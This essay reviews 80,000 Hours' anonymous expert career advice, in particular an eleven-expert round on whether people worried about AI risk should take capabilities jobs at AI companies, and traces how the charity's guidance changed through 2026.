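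CSET says it quickly became the world's largest AI policy research organisation. It published a paper on the importance of AI chips a year before semiconductor shortages made headlines. In 2025 its researchers studied nearly 3,000 AI-related defence contracts to identify companies supplying the Chinese military, and its staff testified before committees in both houses of Congress. It also held a private workshop on the automation of AI research. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst who helped found CSET, became its interim executive director in September 2025 and plans more work on the most advanced AI systems.

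The contributor's description was therefore fair at the time, and much of CSET's work is still about chips, China and military procurement. But Open Philanthropy was paying for expertise that officials could use when AI became urgent, and officials have since used it. A better criticism might be that CSET has partly adopted the outlook it was supposed to correct. It called its first spring symposium *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*, which suggests a concern with technological superiority.

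A title is weak evidence, though, and CSET's annual report is a poor guide to its influence because it is written partly for donors and mostly lists activities. The contributor to entry 13 doesn't say in that answer which projects should have received the money instead, so there is nothing to compare the grant with.

The recommendation in entry 1 doesn't depend on whether the grant was a good one. A new institute with experienced staff and five years of funding can be an excellent first employer even if its funder should have spent the money on something else.

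### Government and politics

A contributor to entry 3 thought that effective altruism had far too few people in government. Most people who go into government spend years doing things that aren't very useful before they have the prestige and connections to influence much. In party politics, they may spend years helping constituents with the local parks for a chance at a cabinet post. The contributor worried that the movement discourages people from starting on a path with no direct impact for a decade, because it gives them little respect for doing so.

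One anonymous respondent thought the movement might still want quite a few people in careers that succeed only one time in ten or twenty. Their example included a one-in-a-hundred chance of becoming President or Prime Minister, which is far too high for almost anybody. Another answer in entry 3 gives a more realistic example, somebody who rises high in the transport department and can then switch to something more important when the need arises. That need has now arisen for AI. CSET staff spent part of 2025 commenting on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and on a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. An official who joined any department in 2019 would by now have seven years' experience of how such decisions get made.

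In entry 5, 80,000 Hours' *How risk-averse should talented young people be about their careers?*, a contributor advises people who want to influence "the halls of power" to do something mainstream first, to build credibility and connections. The contributor had told many students about to leave law school that joining a standard nonprofit was the worst thing they could do. People without political ambitions, the contributor said, could go straight into something risky.

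The founding of CSET supports this advice. Open Philanthropy justified the grant partly by the credentials of the team, which included former staff of the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, as well as a former chief judge. Toner is a partial exception, since she worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing before joining CSET. For people who need a doctorate as a credential for government, a contributor to entry 1 recommends getting through it "quickly and well enough", whereas the advice to future safety researchers is that their PhD needs to be really good.

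One contributor to entry 4 would probably go into politics if they were 18 again. They expected it to be a big personal sacrifice, because politicians constantly have to compromise morally. But they thought they could have joined a successful campaign and would now have far more influence. However, an 18-year-old has to choose a campaign before knowing whether it will succeed.

A contributor to *How should the effective altruism community think about diversity?* (2020), entry 14 in the 80,000 Hours series, wants more people with a "hardcore policy/politics background", as well as more historians and economists. The entry also cites a 2017 survey of the movement in which 682 people placed themselves on the left or centre-left and 35 on the right or centre-right. The contributor who cited the survey worried that this imbalance would slow the movement's growth and cause it to miss ideas. The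 imbalance is also a practical problem for anyone hoping to place people in Washington, where conservatives hold power much of the time.

A contributor to entry 8 says that people interested in machine learning should start building things and people interested in policy should start writing about it. This is the quickest way to begin, requires few resources and gives employers something to judge. But a contributor to entry 13 is sceptical of most of the non-technical research that people in the movement produce. They often see pieces that are too general, have too little evidence behind them and change nobody's mind, and they say that publishing online is useful only if the right people read the work. A beginner can still learn from writing a piece that those people never read, as long as they don't assume it has influenced anyone.

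## The later round on jobs that advance AI, and the charity's guidance since

In the later written round, 80,000 Hours asked specialists whether people who want to prevent an AI-related catastrophe should be open to jobs that involve capabilities work, which makes AI systems better at tasks, or avoid them. The staff thought the question was hard, partly because some safety research also makes AI more capable. Many jobs that prepare people for safety research also involve capabilities work.

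### Twenty-two people, eleven answers

The staff chose the 22 people they thought were best informed, knowing that these people held a range of views, and asked each to summarize their position. Eleven replied, and the charity published their answers in full, with minor edits, labelled Expert 1 to Expert 11. An online bibliography dates the 80,000 Hours article to 2023, and a critic had read it by 16 May that year. The answers may be older, since Expert 8 uses attendance figures from 2021 and Expert 11 seems to refer to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as a future model.

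This design fixed several problems with the spoken interviews. The experts had time to think, everyone answered the same question, and the numbers let readers see which opinions came from the same person. Readers still don't know who employs each expert, which matters on a question about AI companies. The charity could have said whether each expert worked for one without making anyone much easier to identify.

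The staff thought the eleven answers probably gave a reasonable picture of the range of views among the people they had asked, but the answers can't show how common each view was. Four of the eleven experts who answered oppose capabilities work by default. Because another eleven didn't reply, the share among all 22 could be anywhere from 18% to 68%. Even a full set of replies would not have measured expert opinion in general, because the staff had picked people partly for their differences.

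### Less time for safety

Experts 3, 5, 7 and 9 start from the view that AI is advancing faster than people are learning to control it. Expert 9 thinks somebody will probably deploy the first AGI before anyone has solved alignment, so even a small slowdown helps. In Expert 9's view, a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities gives safety researchers more time and also speeds up their work. Expert 7, who wrote only one sentence, allows for capabilities research that has a large benefit of some other kind, but advises scepticism by default.

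Expert 3 answers a common defence of capabilities work, that researchers can't do real alignment work until they have more capable systems to study. Suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and humanity has five years after inventing AGI before someone destroys everything. Those five years are enough to solve half the problem. The other half takes ten years without AGI, so work must start at least ten years before AGI arrives. If capabilities researchers make AGI arrive in eight years instead of ten, a tenth of the problem will still be unsolved when the five years run out.

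This example assumes that the five years after AGI are fixed. Expert 6 describes how faster progress now could give researchers more time with systems that are nearly AGI. If companies already spend heavily on training large models, they have less room to increase spending suddenly when AGI is close, so the last stage may be slower. But expert 6 also notes that much alignment research doesn't need the most capable models, which limits the benefit.

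Expert 5 worries most about publication, because companies that publish advances, release their models or show off exciting results draw more people and money into the race. "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting," the expert writes. Expert 5 does not tell people to leave AI altogether, but suggests jobs at companies that keep their research private and don't push the limits of AI capabilities.

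Expert 3 also accepts some private research, if the team understands the dangers and is able to hold back an unsafe system. But this expert expects most teams to keep publishing while promising to become secretive later. And if several teams believe they are careful enough, the most overoptimistic one decides what happens to everyone. Neither expert discusses the problem that outsiders can't easily check a system's safety when its makers publish nothing about it.

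### Which work, and at what level

Expert 6 thinks the label "capabilities" is a poor guide to whether a project is good or bad, and cares most about whether the work removes a bottleneck on the way to AGI. The main example is making it more efficient to train large models that understand the world, through better model designs, training algorithms or hardware. Expert 6 thinks publishing such work is probably harmful, though not obviously so, and would avoid it unless it clearly helps alignment or comes with careful safeguards. They don't consider the chance to learn something a good enough reason.

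Most academic machine learning falls outside this category, and expert 6 tells students not to worry, because very few student projects matter. Training an existing language model to follow its makers' intentions also makes it more useful, but gives it little extra understanding of the world. Expert 2 likewise defends research closely tied to capabilities, such as amplification, in which people use AI systems to help them supervise more capable ones. Expert 2 thinks a complete solution will need this work too, so people who only do "purer" safety research are leaving a gap.

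Experts 1 and 4 pay more attention to seniority. Expert 1 thinks the skills junior technical staff gain usually outweigh the harm they add, but that they should ask about joining a company's safety team before settling for a pure capabilities role. Expert 1 considers raising money for an AI company or publicising its results worse, because this can speed up the whole field and teaches little that is useful in safety work. Expert 4 would support taking a junior job to learn, but not to lobby colleagues about risk, since only very senior people can do that effectively. Senior staff can therefore do more good and more harm than junior staff, and their effect depends largely on what they were hired to do.

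### Skills, influence and trust

Expert 8 makes the fullest case for taking capabilities jobs. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, had been on the edge of AI safety a few years earlier, but many people had come to see it as a valuable long-term bet. Expert 8 expects the same to happen to other areas that look like capabilities work today, such as security and the study of how models cope with unfamiliar data. They also think that safety researchers do much of their good by influencing the norms of their field and employer, so it helps to have them in many specialties.

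Expert 10 agrees that speeding up capabilities is bad, but thinks one engineer or researcher usually speeds them up so little that better safety research, influence and career capital can easily outweigh the harm.

Expert 11 thinks the main thing people can affect is whether the first two to five companies to develop transformative AI can deal with each other and the public in good faith. If they can, they might agree on rules that stop many smaller companies from forming and doing something rash. Expert 11 would accept a capabilities job at a major company if the employee could, without deception, make one company 1% less likely to expect another to betray it, though 0.1% might be too little.

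Nobody could measure such a change in what one company privately expects of another, and most junior engineers have no part in relations between companies. Expert 11 also tells people who can't judge these relationships to stay out of capabilities research entirely. The answer therefore recommends the job to far fewer people than it first seems to. It also says that an employee with an idea that would bring AGI six months closer should probably hide it from their employer, which seems inconsistent with acting in good faith.

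### One researcher in six thousand

Expert 8 tries to estimate the size of the harm. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher enlarges the field by 1/6,000. If AGI were ten years away and progress rose in proportion to the number of researchers, that person would bring AGI forward by about 15 hours.

Expert 9 objects to this kind of averaging because a few top researchers and engineers make a large part of the progress. Suppose the best 60 of the 6,000 produce half of it. One more person at their level would bring AGI forward by about a month, and one more ordinary researcher by about seven hours. This makes the job look much worse for a few people and slightly better for everyone else. However, leading AI companies try hard to hire top people, so a person who gets an offer has some reason to think they might be one of those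 few.

The figure of 6,000 is also doubtful. Most academic authors are not working on bottlenecks to AGI by expert 6's standard, so the relevant group is smaller and each member's share is larger.

Even if the harm from a capabilities job is tiny, the person might do more good elsewhere. 80,000 Hours estimates in *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. By expert 8's method, one more person adds 1/1,000 to that field. The benefit of a capabilities job has to be greater than the benefit of this alternative, as well as outweigh the harm.

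Expert 8 says the argument doesn't apply to big actors such as companies and funders. It doesn't fully apply to 80,000 Hours either, because the charity has to consider its readers' combined effect. If 60 of them took the advice, they would enlarge the field by 1%.

### Keeping an independent view

Several experts worry that people who join an AI company will gradually adopt its outlook. Expert 4 would not be surprised if someone joined to learn, made friends with AI researchers, came to admire the systems and ended up thinking the risk is overblown, without hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. To prevent this, expert 4 wants people to keep friends who worry about AI risk and to keep reading about it. Expert 1 has seen staff at these companies come to believe that alignment will be fairly easy, and would prefer that researchers spend part of their careers elsewhere.

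Expert 10 advises people not to depend on the job so much, financially or psychologically, that they couldn't leave. The expert also advises them to spend at least 95% of their working time doing the job well, since criticism has more force from a high performer, and to use the rest to ask about the company's decisions and object when something seems wrong.

Employees who object can suffer for it, though. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80000_Hours and Koehler, 2024) repeated some of this advice, and a commenter called yanni kyriacos responded by describing how they had reported a bullying manager at 23. The company fired the manager, but kyriacos called reporting them the hardest thing they had ever done and quit immediately afterwards. Another commenter, huw, had represented about 100 colleagues in a pay dispute, then faced intimidating meetings and learned to keep quiet. Neither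 case involved AI, but both suggest that new employees should not count on being able to speak up when their company does wrong.

### From the answers to the charity's advice

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours published a review of careers at leading AI companies and named the anonymous answers as one of two surveys it drew on. The charity copied into the review expert 1's warning that people should "always assume" their workplace affects them psychologically, and much of expert 4's description of changing one's mind without a good argument. The review's list of harmful technical work comes almost word for word from expert 6, and its advice to pay attention and be ready to leave comes from expert 10.

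The charity's overall recommendation was "it's complicated". It thought advancing AI capabilities was probably harmful in general, but that many jobs that involve it, especially junior ones, were not. It didn't adopt expert 5's rule about secrecy or expert 9's condemnation of people who speed up AI for the sake of safety.

The charity began revising the review in May 2024, because events of the previous year had made the staff more worried about these companies. OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty, and he had returned after employees threatened to leave. Several senior safety staff had since resigned, reportedly because OpenAI had not given them the computing power it had promised. OpenAI had also financially pressured departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it.

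| Subject | June 2023 | August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs to avoid without great trust in the company | Some work on training very large models, marketing, commercialisation and fundraising | The vast majority, including most capabilities research, product, sales, design and operations |
| Changing the company from inside | One of the listed advantages | A possible bonus, but probably not a big reason to join |
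| The companies | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all "reasonably inclined towards safety" | Specific concerns about OpenAI, and an outside rating with Anthropic first |

The charity kept "it's complicated" as its verdict, but in the new version it advises far more people to stay away. It also rejects the argument that somebody else would do the job anyway. A company that makes someone an offer probably expects them to do better work than the next candidate, and if the work is harmful, doing it better causes more harm. The charity quotes expert 8's estimate in a footnote. It is wary of the estimate because people can use this kind of reasoning to justify unethical acts, but admits there is something to it.

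Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, had told the charity's podcast that its guidelines were "very wrong". He thought it was acceptable to take a safety job at a company after checking that its safety work was real. But he argued that nobody who fears extinction from AI should build frontier systems at OpenAI or DeepMind to gain career capital or influence, since there are plenty of other places to get experience with AI. The 2024 version comes closer to this view, but still makes an exception for people who trust a company enough. His objection applies most strongly to that exception, because employees usually hear the case for trusting a company from colleagues who already trust it.

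The critic who wrote in May 2023 was concerned that people could apply to OpenAI or Anthropic through the job board without reading any of the charity's articles, and asked for warnings in the listings themselves. The suggestion was practical, and the board does influence where people work. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports a survey of 91 organisations that found about 181 new placements through the board, though not all of these were in AI. The critic also doubted advice from researchers whom technology companies pay or fund. Readers can't tell whether any of the eleven experts are paid or funded this way, so the doubt remains.

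The current version of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) keeps the 2024 text with small changes, and parts of it are out of date. For example, the charity still treats work done after a model's initial training as less likely to bring transformative AI closer, but since late 2024 AI companies have made much of their progress by applying reinforcement learning at that stage. Someone who relied on this distinction today could end up doing the kind of work they wanted to avoid.

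### Advice for a shorter timeline

According to the same review, companies might build powerful general AI "in the next few decades". The charity now bases its strategy on the assumption that this could happen much sooner. 80000_Hours and Bowerman (2025) announced that March, in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, that the charity would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. In 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the staff called AGI by 2030 plausible and wrote that most of them would not have predicted this five years earlier, around when the anonymous series ended.

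The charity kept its older articles online but planned little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. It still doesn't think everyone should work on AI, and refers readers with other priorities to organisations such as Animal Advocacy Careers. It also warns that people at AI companies can do a lot of accidental harm and need to keep checking that their work is good.

Benjamin Todd's book *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good* came out in May 2026, with two new chapters on AI. In an interview summarised in *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (80000_Hours, 2026), Todd described three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He thinks people without an AI background can move into useful work within a couple of months, in operations, communications or policy as well as research. He suggests reading the essentials, asking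 people at target organisations what they need, applying widely and producing a piece of work to show employers.

This is hard to reconcile, especially in Todd's fastest scenario, with entry 7's estimate that mastery often takes ten to twenty years. The conflict is smallest for people in mid-career. A manager or civil servant with twenty years' experience has already put in the time, and may only need to learn enough about AI to apply that experience.

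New graduates have a harder choice. A graduate might do one unit of good a year by starting now, or three units a year after ten years of training. If the chance to influence AI lasts three years, starting now yields three units and training yields nothing. If it lasts 20 years, starting now yields 20 and training yields 30. On these figures, training is better on average unless the short window is more than about 77% likely. If training only doubles what the graduate can do, starting now is at least as good in both cases. A year of work just before AGI may also be worth more than a year long before it, which would favour starting now. Todd says that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest timeline, and advises people to consider how much influence they have at their stage of career.

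The charity's message is more urgent for people already at frontier AI companies. In *What should you do next?*, 80,000 Hours tells them that their expertise and influence "may disappear soon", and gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees questioned the company's political activities and obtained some commitments. Jade Leung left to become chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo left and founded a forecasting group. In two of the three examples, people had their influence after leaving, which supports expert 1's advice to spend time both inside and outside. But the charity picked successful cases, which don't show how many employees stayed and changed nothing.

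Some of the newer advice resembles answers from the original series. The wide range of jobs Todd recommends would probably please the contributor who objected to having only ten legitimate careers. But Todd bases the advice on surveys in which organisations named the staff they lacked, and doesn't credit the contributors. When the series ended, the staff of 80,000 Hours called many of the answers "really interesting" and some provocative, but did not say that any had changed their recommendations. They did keep the format, and in 2024 they published a four-part series of anonymous answers from more than a dozen specialists, introduced in *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?*
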